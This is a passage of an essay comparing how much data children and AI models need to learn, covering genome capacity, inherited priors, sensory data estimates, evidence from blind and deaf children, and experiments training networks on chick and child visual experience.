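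Patel asked why, if models learn so well from their prompts, companies build so many practice environments to teach them particular programs. Amodei answered that the aim is to train models on a wide enough range of tasks that they generalise to others. He had seen this happen when OpenAI went from training GPT-1 on a narrow collection of fiction to training GPT-2 on a broad sample of the web. This explains why developers want variety, but not why people can generalise from so much less of it. Amodei called the difference a puzzle and guessed that it probably doesn't matter.

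### Whether the explanations add up

Knoche writes that his factors "collectively look adequate to explain the gap". This is a judgement, since he doesn't estimate how much of the gap each factor explains. The factors also overlap. Much of what a child brings to a new task comes from years of seeing and hearing, so sensory data and earlier learning are partly the same factor. A child's world model comes from that experience too, and curiosity is part of what evolution supplied. Multiplying the factors' effects together as if they were independent would count some of them twice.

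Knoche says that the weight of each factor depends on the comparison, which limits how far he can combine them. The small computer in a car may help to explain the gap in driving, but not the gap in language. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens has read about 110,000 times as many words as a thirteen-year-old has heard. Patel calculates that making the model larger could reduce the data it needs by at most a factor of about ten. Repeating the text could reduce it by another factor of about four. Even if these reductions were independent, evolution, the senses and better methods would have to explain a remaining factor of more than 2,500. Perhaps they can, but Knoche's argument would be much the same if the remainder were ten times larger or smaller.

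Knoche's argument shows that the raw ratio is poor evidence for an undiscovered algorithm, because it doesn't correct for several large differences between people and models. But to show that AI needs no such algorithm, he would have to show that little of the gap remains after correcting for them. Byrnes concedes that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent, but rejects it for other reasons, including that people keep learning throughout life and that cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

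### Where the two sides differ

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. How much did evolution put into the newborn brain? Patel argues that the genome is far too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters, and that evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning. Knoche agrees that space is limited but thinks that inherited structure and rewards could still save a lot of data. If evolution's contribution is a compact recipe for learning, the recipe may itself be the better algorithm that Patel has in mind.

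2. How much do the senses contribute? Knoche counts a child's sensory experience as training data. Patel and Byrnes reply that people born blind, who miss most of it, are about as intelligent as everyone else.

3. How do people and machines compare when both have the same data? Gwern thinks they come out roughly level on narrow tests. Byrnes thinks that machines would still be worse at driving. Both could be right, because learning a narrow task is much easier than learning everything a teenager knows.

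4. How much data can extra computation replace? Knoche expects larger models and imagined practice to replace a lot. Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count when comparing people with machines. Someone who plays chess in her head is paying little attention to the world around her, so her imagined games use up time in which she could have taken in new data. If AlphaZero needed 40 million games, he thinks that number still matters even if all but a hundred took place inside its own simulator.

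5. How quickly does an already trained learner pick up a new skill? Hinton sees little difference between a student and a large model. Patel says that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, and that a pretrained model can't. Tests of new skills avoid much of the argument over priors, since both learners arrive with one, although the two priors may suit different tasks.

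## What evolution could have stored in the genome

Each base pair in DNA can take one of four forms, so it carries at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neuroscience paper *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. It is implausible that every base pair helps to build the brain, so the brain's share is probably smaller. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, apparently by counting a whole byte for each base pair, but the fourfold difference doesn't affect his argument.

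A brain has far more connections than the genome could list, so nobody inherits anything like the weights of a trained network, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, or 1e14 synapses. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 100 billion, so a full list of connections would need 3.7e15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, the list would be 17,000 times too long. Patel guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would need nearly 7,000 times the genome's capacity.

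Some animals could, in principle, store their full wiring in the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and their wiring is nearly the same in every worm of a given strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) that a full table of its connections takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. A large brain has to grow from rules instead. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Zador's more interesting example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction is short, but carrying it out takes a huge amount of learning.

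The genome is small compared with a brain, but not compared with the language a child hears. A child hears 100 million words by the age of thirteen. At about six bytes a word, that is 600 megabytes of plain text, and compression would shrink it several times over. Most of the genome has nothing to do with language, but a lack of space can't by itself rule out a large inherited contribution.

### Why a short prior can save a lot of data

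A standard result in learning theory relates the size of a prior to the amount of data it saves. Suppose a learner has to choose among a finite set H of hypotheses, each of which gives a yes or no answer to every possible case, and that one of them is always right. The learner sees m random examples with their correct answers and picks any hypothesis that fits them all. The result bounds the number of examples the learner needs before it can trust its choice.

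Call a hypothesis bad if it gives the wrong answer in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a particular bad hypothesis fits all m examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, where |H| is the number in the set, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

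If ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner's error rate will be at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With 2^1000 hypotheses, ln|H| is 693 and ln(1/δ) is 3, so the learner needs about 69,600 examples. A prior that cuts the set to 2^100 hypotheses lowers this to about 7,200. The full set divides into 2^900 groups of that size, so specifying the right one takes 900 bits, or 113 bytes. The human genome could hold more than 6 million priors of that length.

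This example may understate how much priors can help. In it, each bit of the prior removed one bit of uncertainty, and at that rate the genome would hardly help a learner as large as a frontier model. Five trillion one-byte parameters amount to 4e13 bits, and the genome's 6 billion bits could settle about 0.015 per cent of them, which is Patel's objection in mathematical form.

But specifying the right group takes 900 bits only if it has no shorter description. A short description of a simple regularity can rule out an enormous number of hypotheses. For example, a network layer that connects each of 10,000 pixels to each of 10,000 units has 100 million weights. If each unit connects only to a three-by-three patch of pixels, and all the units share the same nine weights, then only nine numbers remain to be learned. That rule fits in a sentence, and it works because an object looks much the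 same wherever it appears in a picture. Engineers call such networks convolutional, and they took the idea partly from studies of the visual cortex. The value of a prior therefore depends much more on how well it matches the world than on how long it is.

The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but many learners need far fewer. It assumes that the right hypothesis is in the set, and a child whose inherited prior excluded the grammar of her language could never learn it, however much she heard. It also assumes that examples are drawn independently at random, which sentences in a conversation are not, and that the remaining hypotheses are equally likely. It doesn't account for computation, and no computer could check 2^100 hypotheses one at a time. Finally, it doesn't show how anyone would find the right 900 bits.

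### Forms that a compact prior can take

Zador argues that animals are so capable so young mainly because their genomes supply behaviour and brain structure, rather than because they have an undiscovered learning algorithm. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. He points out that a species born with 98 per cent of its adult ability will outcompete one born with 50 per cent that needs a month to learn the rest, other things being equal. Learning is the better strategy when the environment changes too fast for genes to follow, or when it eventually leads to greater skill.

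These examples involve fixed behaviour, which does little to explain how people learn algebra. *Wiring rules* can also provide a framework for learning. When young rats first leave the nest, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to map the surroundings. Rats are born with the ability to make maps, but they have to learn each one. If the cortex repeats one basic circuit, as Byrnes believes, a single set of instructions could serve for sight, hearing and thought.

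Evolution could also supply *learning rules*, which determine how a connection changes with experience. One rule can govern millions of connections. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) takes this approach and describes earlier work by Pedersen and Risi, who merged the rules of connections that behaved alike and then evolved the smaller set again. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats the genome as a compressed record of the initial wiring and the learning mechanisms. It describes one kind of artificial genome that stores only a range of likely values for each weight, and development picks a value at random from that range.

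Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads Convergent Research, argued in an interview with Patel that evolution's most important discovery was the brain's *reward functions*. These are also called loss functions, and they measure the error that learning reduces or the reward that it increases. A language model in pretraining has only one, for next-token prediction. Marblestone thinks the brain has many, which differ between regions and stages of growth. They could reduce the amount of data the brain needs by directing attention. Zador notes that monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they encounter them. A baby with a crude face detector and a reward for looking at faces will collect plenty of data about them, from which her cortex can learn the rest.

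It is harder to see how genes could specify a reward for something abstract, such as the good opinion of one's colleagues. Marblestone, drawing on Byrnes's work, suggests that older parts of the brain respond to crude signals, such as something small scuttling, and that other regions learn to predict the response. A person can then feel alarm on hearing that there is a spider on her back, even though she inherited no detector for that sentence. This would extend a few inherited reactions to things that no ancestor met. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has built a system that learns from a child's data this way, so there is no measure of how much data it saves.

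Evolution could also have stored *developmental timing* in the genome. Genes can control when each part of the brain matures and when it becomes hard to change, so that later regions learn from earlier ones that have already settled. Humans have an unusually long childhood in which this can happen. Some training also happens before any experience of the world. Before a mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and neuroscientists think these waves help wire the visual system. *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites evidence that human foetuses already respond to face-like patterns in the womb.

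### Growing a network from a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues built an artificial genome to find out how much it could hold. They gave every neuron in a network a binary label representing the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A second, much smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and calculates the strength of the connection between them. This small network is the genome, and running it on every pair of neurons corresponds to development. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They used its output as the large network's new starting weights and repeated the process many times.

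The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had 636,010 parameters and got about 98 per cent right after ordinary training. A genome with 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer, produced a network that got 94 per cent right with no further training. A genome with 613 parameters still achieved 79 per cent, where guessing would get 10. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller than the network produced one that got 76 per cent right before any further training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained network. In the video game BeamRider, a genome about 3,500 times smaller than the network still produced one that played well from the first game.

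This inborn skill took a lot of data to produce. The researchers ran 500 rounds on the digits with 10,000 images each, so the network processed 5 million images, counting repeats. Ordinary training processed about 1.2 million, in about 20 passes through 60,000 images. The artificial genome moved learning from the individual to its ancestors and increased the total data processed.

Its networks also learned no faster than networks that started from random weights. On the photographs, they began at a higher level and then improved along the same curve, as if they had skipped the first part of training. A head start like this saves a fixed amount of data on a task that the ancestors faced, but it can't explain how people learn tasks that their ancestors never faced.

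Tests on new tasks gave mixed results. The genome from the digits slightly slowed learning when the network had to recognise clothing. The genome from the photographs cut training on pictures of house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying every weight directly worked just as well, but took 92 times as many numbers. Most of what carried over was in the lowest layers, which detect simple visual features. A network that inherited only the first layer reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes if the genome supplied that layer, and after 4.8 if the researchers copied it directly. Inheriting only the last two layers was worse than starting from random weights.

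Compression also seems to filter out bad habits. A simulated cheetah trained to run without the genome often learned to tumble or to slide along on its back. Cheetahs grown from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger. Zador had already suggested that a small genome might be an advantage because it forces evolution to keep general rules and discard quirks. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so our genome's size is not a hard limit. A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), found similar benefits on two other tasks, and the compressed networks did better than directly trained ones as the tasks became harder.

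The comparison with biology is loose. These genomes were between 5 and 3,500 times smaller than their networks, whereas a human genome is at least 17,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues also let each genome absorb what its network had learned during its life, which real genomes can't do. They chose this method because it is much faster than natural selection. Their results show that a compact genome can carry useful skill, some of which can transfer to related tasks. But they fall far short of showing that 750 megabytes could account for the human advantage in learning language.

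### Preparing a network for language

Evolution could have made languages easier to learn by giving learners a preference for some kinds of pattern over others. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; later version in *Nature Communications*, 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network such a preference. They started from a model by Yang and Piantadosi that learns artificial languages from ten or fewer examples. Each artificial language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". The model uses Bayesian inference. It gives each possible rule a starting probability, which is higher for simpler rules, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives.

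McCoy and Griffiths transferred this preference for simple rules to a neural network by training it on many learning tasks. For each task, they drew a language at random from the Bayesian model, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. After 25,000 rounds, they tested the network on 56 new languages. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian model, while an identical network without this training needed about ten times as many. The trained network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language that might take the Bayesian model days. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) applied the same method to learning concepts.

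The advantage nearly vanished when McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks on real language, 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. The prepared network had a perplexity of 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75, where perplexity is roughly the number of words that remain plausible as the next one. Preparation helped more when there was less data. It lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on a thirty-second of the text. It also helped with sentences that repeat a structure several times, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resemble patterns in the artificial languages. A preference for simple strings of letters is evidently only a small part of what a child would need to learn English from so few words.

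*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network did not acquire a Bayesian prior. It argues that practice only gave the network a good starting point, and that the network did well because McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data on each language. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it fitted its training examples better and new strings worse. They also object that the original test considered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which the network had already seen.

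Their clearest example is a language in which each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 of each letter, the network correctly predicted where a string would end for up to 38 of each. Beyond that, it predicted the end too early. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's model learned the rule itself, which works for any number.

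Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that practising on a single artificial language could help a network as much as practising on 5,000, provided that it led the network to build a useful mechanism, such as a counter. They suggest that practice helps by giving the network mechanisms it can reuse on later tasks. They argue convincingly that this falls short of a Bayesian prior, but a set of useful mechanisms is still a prior in the broader sense, and it can reduce the amount of data the network needs.

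Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, gave language models this kind of preparation on a larger scale, in the simulated-grid experiment that Knoche cites. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once at each step, each according to the states of its neighbours. They used 12 by 12 grids with ten possible cell states, and made a new rule for each sequence by giving a tiny neural network random weights. They discarded sequences that a file-compression program could shrink to less than half their size, since these were too predictable. To predict the next step, a model had to infer the rule from earlier steps. They trained the model on 164 million tokens of these sequences before training it on any text.

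The preparation made models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters learn faster from text. The largest needed about 61 billion tokens to match the final score that an unprepared model reached after 98 billion, and it finished with nearly 6 per cent lower perplexity. In a separate comparison, preparation with automata worked better than preparation with almost ten times as much ordinary text (1.6 billion tokens). The gains on reasoning tests were small. For example, the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

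Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones. Resetting those layers before the model began to read removed more of the gain than resetting anything else. Compared with models with random weights, the prepared models also had 22 times as many components for finding an earlier match to the current pattern. As in the experiments with artificial languages, the models seem to have acquired general tools.

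A genome could easily encode the equivalent of this recipe, because the program that generates the grids is short, and the brain's spontaneous activity before birth may serve a similar purpose. Unlike the artificial genome, this preparation gave an advantage that grew as training went on. But a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with a factor of tens or hundreds of thousands, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that compact priors for language exist and that developers haven't yet found them all, but it doesn't show how much of the gap a series of such discoveries could close.

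### Skills too recent for evolution

These priors help only if they suit the task. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, used this point against the evolutionary explanation in a 2025 interview with Patel. He accepts that evolution may have helped people a great deal with sight, hearing and movement, which their ancestors depended on for hundreds of millions of years. But nobody's ancestors needed to write programs, and mathematics beyond simple counting is only a few thousand years old. Yet people learn both from little data and become reliable at them. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning, not just a complicated prior for particular tasks.

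The usual reply is that new skills reuse old abilities. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a part of the brain for it, yet people who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex specialised for written words, in nearly the same place whatever script they use. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this reuse of older brain circuits neuronal recycling. Mathematics may similarly draw on an older sense of space and quantity, and programming on the ability to follow instructions and plan. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation for other people to learn, and the ones that survived presumably suit human brains.

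Zador makes a broader version of this reply. Modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years, and he sees no sign that their brains use any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. He infers that language and reason may be fairly easy to acquire once the older foundations are in place, and that the gap between a mouse and a person may be smaller than the gap between current AI and a mouse. He wrote this in 2019, before language models could do much reasoning. They have since become good at mathematics and programming while robots still struggle with housework, which suggests that abstract skills are the easier part for machines. But the models learned those skills from vast amounts of text, so their success doesn't explain why people need so little.

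Nor do people learn mathematics especially fast. An hour of it every school day for twelve years adds up to about 2,000 hours, and many pupils still leave school knowing little mathematics. But at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, that is only 4 million words, so the gap in data is still very large.

The reply refutes the claim that evolution can't have helped with programming at all. Sutskever's main point still stands, because an old ability helps with a new task only if the learner can work out from a few examples how to apply it. Whatever makes this possible must be general, whether it comes from the brain's wiring, its rewards or its rule for changing connections. Evolution could have produced it as a compact recipe for learning.

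### The cost of finding a good prior

A good prior takes little space to store, but evolution may have needed an enormous amount of computation to find one. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount in a 2020 report on how much computation it might take to train transformative AI. For her "evolution anchor", one of several comparisons with biology, she estimated that all the nervous systems in the world together perform about 1e25 FLOP per second, most of it in tiny creatures such as worms. She multiplied this by the time since neurons first appeared, more than 1e16 seconds. The result is about 1e41 FLOP, or 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4.

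If developers had to repeat that search, the human example would be of little use to them. Cotra treated the estimate of 1e41 FLOP as close to an upper limit and gave it only about a tenth of the weight in her forecast. Evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not intelligence, and most of the computation took place in worms. Natural selection also gets very little information from each life, because it depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves, while backpropagation gets far more from each batch of data. Engineers can also start with networks that already process images and language, and they can study brains directly.

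The estimate could also be too low. It counts the computation done by nervous systems but leaves out their environment, at least some of which a developer would need to simulate to rerun evolution. There is also a selection effect, because we could only have arisen on a planet where intelligence evolved. We therefore can't tell whether evolution on Earth was typical or extremely lucky.

How many trials a search needs depends mainly on whether partial success is visible. A researcher looking for the 900-bit prior from the earlier example, and able to recognise it only when every bit was right, might have to try 2^900 possibilities, or about 1e271. If each bit made a measurable difference by itself, about 900 trials would be enough. Even if each trial took as much computation as a human lifetime (1e24 FLOP on the central estimate), 900 trials would use less than twice the computation that went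 into training Grok 4. Shuvaev and colleagues could find their digit genome in 500 rounds because they could tell from every round how to improve it, but a brain has about 160 million times as many connections as their network.

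## Whether seeing and hearing make up for fewer words

If sensory experience counts as training data, as Knoche argues, children may not learn from little data at all.

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta, has quantified this argument. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. He assumed that each of the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves carries about 10 bytes a second, for a total of 1.1e15 bytes. A language model's training data of 10 trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, comes to 2e13 bytes, about a fiftieth as much. On these figures, a child takes in as much data as the model after about 300 waking hours. In an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world,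 not through language.

### What the optic nerve carries

The figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second per fibre is doubtful. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate in guinea pigs. They showed films of natural scenes to pieces of retina and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. They repeated each film 60 to 100 times. Any variation in a cell's response between showings had to be noise, so they subtracted it from the total variation. The remainder was 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on cell type.

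A cell's firing rate also sets a ceiling on what it can transmit. Suppose it fires R times a second on average, and divide time into bins of length Δt, so that the chance of a signal in any one bin is p = RΔt. The most information it can carry per second is

C = [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / Δt

A cell that fires 8 times a second has a 0.04 probability of firing in any 5-millisecond bin, so it can carry at most about 48 bits a second, even without noise. LeCun's figure of 80 bits a second is therefore more than such a cell could carry. The cells reached roughly a quarter of their maximum rates.

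The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres and carries about 875,000 bits a second. Koch and colleagues estimated from this that the human retina, which has ten times as many ganglion cells, sends data at roughly the speed of an Ethernet connection. The true figure is probably lower, because they treated every cell as a separate channel and neighbouring cells partly repeat each other.

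LeCun has since changed his figures. By September 2025, LeCun (2025) assumed 1 byte a second per fibre, and he kept that rate in *World Models* (2026), a lecture at Brown University. He also raised the model's training text to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each. On these figures, the child takes in 1.1e14 bytes by the age of four, and the model's training text comes to 0.9e14. He still concludes on his slide that the child has seen more data, but the difference has fallen from 50 times as much to about a fifth more.

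Knoche extended the comparison to age twelve and varied the assumptions. His corrected figures use 10 bits a second for each of a million fibres. He adds only 20 per cent for the second eye, because both eyes see mostly the same things.

| Assumptions | Visual data by age 12 | Text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 figures | 3,450 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 170 |
| LeCun's 2024 rate for the eye, corpus of 40 trillion tokens | 3,450 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 43 |
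| Corrected rate for the eye, same corpus after ideal compression | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 15 |
| Corrected rate for the eye, same corpus as stored | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | 4 |

Knoche prefers the ratio of 15, which counts about 4 bits of information in each token instead of the 16 bits it takes to store one. This overstates the child's data relative to the text, because it removes redundancy from the text but leaves most of it in the video. Koch and colleagues corrected only for repetition within one cell's signal over a few hundredths of a second, so if a child looks at the same kitchen every morning, the view is counted in full each time. The estimate for text may also be too low. A corpus of 100 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range for frontier models, would reduce the lowest ratio to 1.5.

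### How many of the bits are useful

LeCun himself gives a good reason to distrust all these ratios. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that learning from video is much harder than learning from text. A language model can assign a probability to every word that might come next, because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. LeCun proposes training models to discard what they can't predict and forecast only an abstract summary of the scene. If that is the right way to learn from sight, a good learner discards most of the 300 terabytes.

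Babies also see less variety than the totals suggest. *ModelVsBaby*, a paper from Indiana University, used recordings from head-mounted cameras and found that infants begin with long stretches of fairly stable input. Scenes with many objects come later in the first year.

Measuring behaviour instead of sensory input gives a very different answer. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements and puts the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. In Twenty Questions, for instance, one player takes a few seconds to think of something, and a good guesser can pick it out from about a million possibilities, which takes 20 bits. At 10 bits a second, twelve years of waking life come to 250 megabytes, and the compressed text corpus is 80,000 times larger. This rate measures what people can act on, not everything their brains absorb,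 so it is no better than LeCun's as a measure of training data. The child's data can exceed the model's by a factor of 170 or fall short by a factor of 80,000, depending on where in the nervous system one measures it.

Counting hours avoids some of this trouble. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, according to LeCun's slides. That is about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. The model learned some intuitive physics, but nobody claims that it understands the world as well as a four-year-old. Video is also plentiful, since people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour.

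Commercial models that accept both images and text have also struggled with simple visual tasks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks such as tracing a line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, while adults scored 94.1, and most of the other models did worse than the average three-year-old. These scores are from late 2025, and several newer generations of models have come out since. They still show that a model can be trained on an enormous number of images without learning to see as a small child does.

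### People who grow up without sight

The main objection to LeCun's argument is that people born blind have normal intelligence, as Patel and Byrnes point out. Byrnes recalled, without checking, that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. That may be too high. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, the auditory nerves have some 60,000, and one recent estimate gives the skin about 230,000 fibres for touch. By that count, a blind child still receives about an eighth of the sensory data. The share may be higher, since Koch and colleagues note that hearing fibres in frogs use up to 90 per cent of their capacity when carrying natural sounds.

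A blind child loses most of her sensory data, but the loss has modest effects on her language. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children with those of several thousand sighted ones. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, with wide variation, but they knew much the same kinds of words. Landau and Gleitman (1985) studied a blind girl who understood "look" as an instruction to explore with her hands. When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. Withagen and colleagues (2013) found that by the age of ten, blind children outperformed sighted classmates on tests of verbal memory. Many causes of blindness also damage the brain, so such studies usually leave out children with further disabilities, which suits this question because it isolates the loss of sight.

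The evidence from deafblind people is weaker than those who cite it usually assume. Helen Keller, the best-known example, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after seeing and hearing a great deal. People who are deafblind from birth are rare, and the usual causes, such as rubella during pregnancy and certain genetic syndromes, often affect the brain as well. Keller's case does show how little bandwidth later learning needs. After infancy, she learned nearly all her language through touch, by finger-spelling and braille, and she earned a university degree.

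If sensory data has diminishing returns and the remaining eighth is enough, as a defender of LeCun could say, then the other seven-eighths can't explain much of the human advantage.

### Growing up without language

Deaf children provide the opposite test, because many see normally but get little language. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) found that deaf adults who had little access to any language in early childhood did poorly on sign language grammar, even after many years of signing. Adults who had heard speech before they went deaf learned to sign well. Early language, whether spoken or signed, seems to prepare a child to learn language later in a way that sight alone does not.

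A lack of language in early life harms more than grammar. Schick and colleagues (2007) tested whether deaf children understood that another person can hold a false belief. Those with hearing parents were behind, while those with deaf parents, who had signed to them from birth, did as well as hearing children. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with their own gestures. These adults held jobs and handled money, but they could not reliably match the number of objects in one set to the number in another when there were more than three.

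Children who lose most of their sensory data do well if they keep language, but losing language causes lasting harm even when most of the sensory data remains. A few tens of millions of words must therefore be worth far more per bit than the rest of the data. This is evidence against the idea that sight makes up for the missing words, at least for abstract thought.

### Touch, action and company

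Blind children still learn from touch, movement and other people, and Knoche can reply that these teach what matters most. A child who acts on the world also chooses her own data. LeCun told Manyika that eight-month-olds in high chairs repeatedly throw their toys to the floor to see whether everything falls, and that a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't fall.

Held and Hein (1963) tested the role of action with pairs of kittens. One kitten walked around a small arena and pulled the other along in a basket. Both received nearly the same visual data, but only the walking kitten produced it by its own movements, and only that kitten learned to guide its paws by sight. This result doesn't extend easily to thought in general. Rivière and Lécuyer (2002) found that young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that severely limits movement, remembered where things were as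 well as healthy children did.

The evidence for social contact is stronger. Nelson and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned children in Romanian orphanages either to foster care or to stay where they were. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81 and those assigned to stay averaged 73, while children who had always lived with their families averaged 109. The children in the orphanages could see and hear, but had few people to respond to them. Foster care changed many things at once, including how much people talked to the children, so the experiment can't separate the effect of social contact from the effect of hearing more language.

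If acting on the world and interacting with other people explain human sample efficiency, the volume of sensory data does not. Acting and interacting give a child better data, such as the answer to a question she has just asked or the result of an experiment she has just tried. An efficient learner may need a way to get such data. Knoche would count that as a difference in circumstances, while Byrnes might count it as part of the algorithm.

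### Training networks on what a chick or a child sees

The most direct way to measure how much the senses contribute is to give a machine the same sensory data as an animal. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this with newborn chicks in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* Each chick hatched in darkness and spent its first week in a chamber where it saw a single virtual object from a narrow range of angles. The researchers then showed each chick its object from new angles, beside an unfamiliar one. Chicks imprint on the first thing they see, so a chick that recognised its object spent more time near it.

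The researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They collected 80,000 images per chamber, a little over two hours' worth at ten images a second, and used them to train vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images. The networks learned without labels, by forming similar internal descriptions of images taken close together in time. They solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks without needing more data.

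The networks' test differed from the chicks' in one important way, because the researchers read out each network's answer with a simple classifier trained on labelled images of both objects, and the chicks were given no labels. The task is also very narrow. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a general-purpose learning method can match a newborn animal at a basic visual skill without millions of photographs.

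In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks without labels on 200 hours of video, recorded over two years by one child's head-mounted camera. Across a range of visual tests, the best networks averaged 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs sorted by category. Networks trained on two other children's recordings did about the same. When the researchers hid part of an object, networks trained to generate images could fill in its rough outline and colour but did poorly on fine detail.

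Two hundred hours is only about 1 per cent of what a four-year-old has seen, so a machine might catch up if it had the rest. In 2021, Orhan calculated that existing methods would need roughly a million years of visual experience to recognise objects as accurately as humans do. In 2023, after experiments with up to 5,000 hours of video, he estimated that 20,000 hours would be enough if developers also enlarged the network and used sharper images. Both numbers are extrapolations, and the drop from a million years to about two years shows how uncertain they are. Still, the second estimate supports Knoche's view that a gap can look enormous simply because the networks in the comparison are too small.

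Learning what words refer to is harder, and the best-known attempt is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* by Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024). They used 61 hours of one child's video, recorded between 6 and 25 months of age, which provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers and another did the same for each utterance. Training raised the similarity s between a frame and the utterance that went with it and lowered the similarity to other utterances. For frame i, the error to reduce was

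−log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)]

where j runs over the utterances in the batch and τ sets how sharply the comparison separates good matches from bad ones.

The researchers then gave the model a word and four pictures from the child's own recordings. Across 22 kinds of object, it chose the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When they shuffled the utterances so that words no longer matched scenes, the score fell to 26.7. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 on the same test. The child's model came close to that with about one ten-thousandth as many captions. But the test favoured the child's model, because the pictures came from the home it had trained on. It scored 34.7 per cent on clean pictures of 64 kinds of object from elsewhere.

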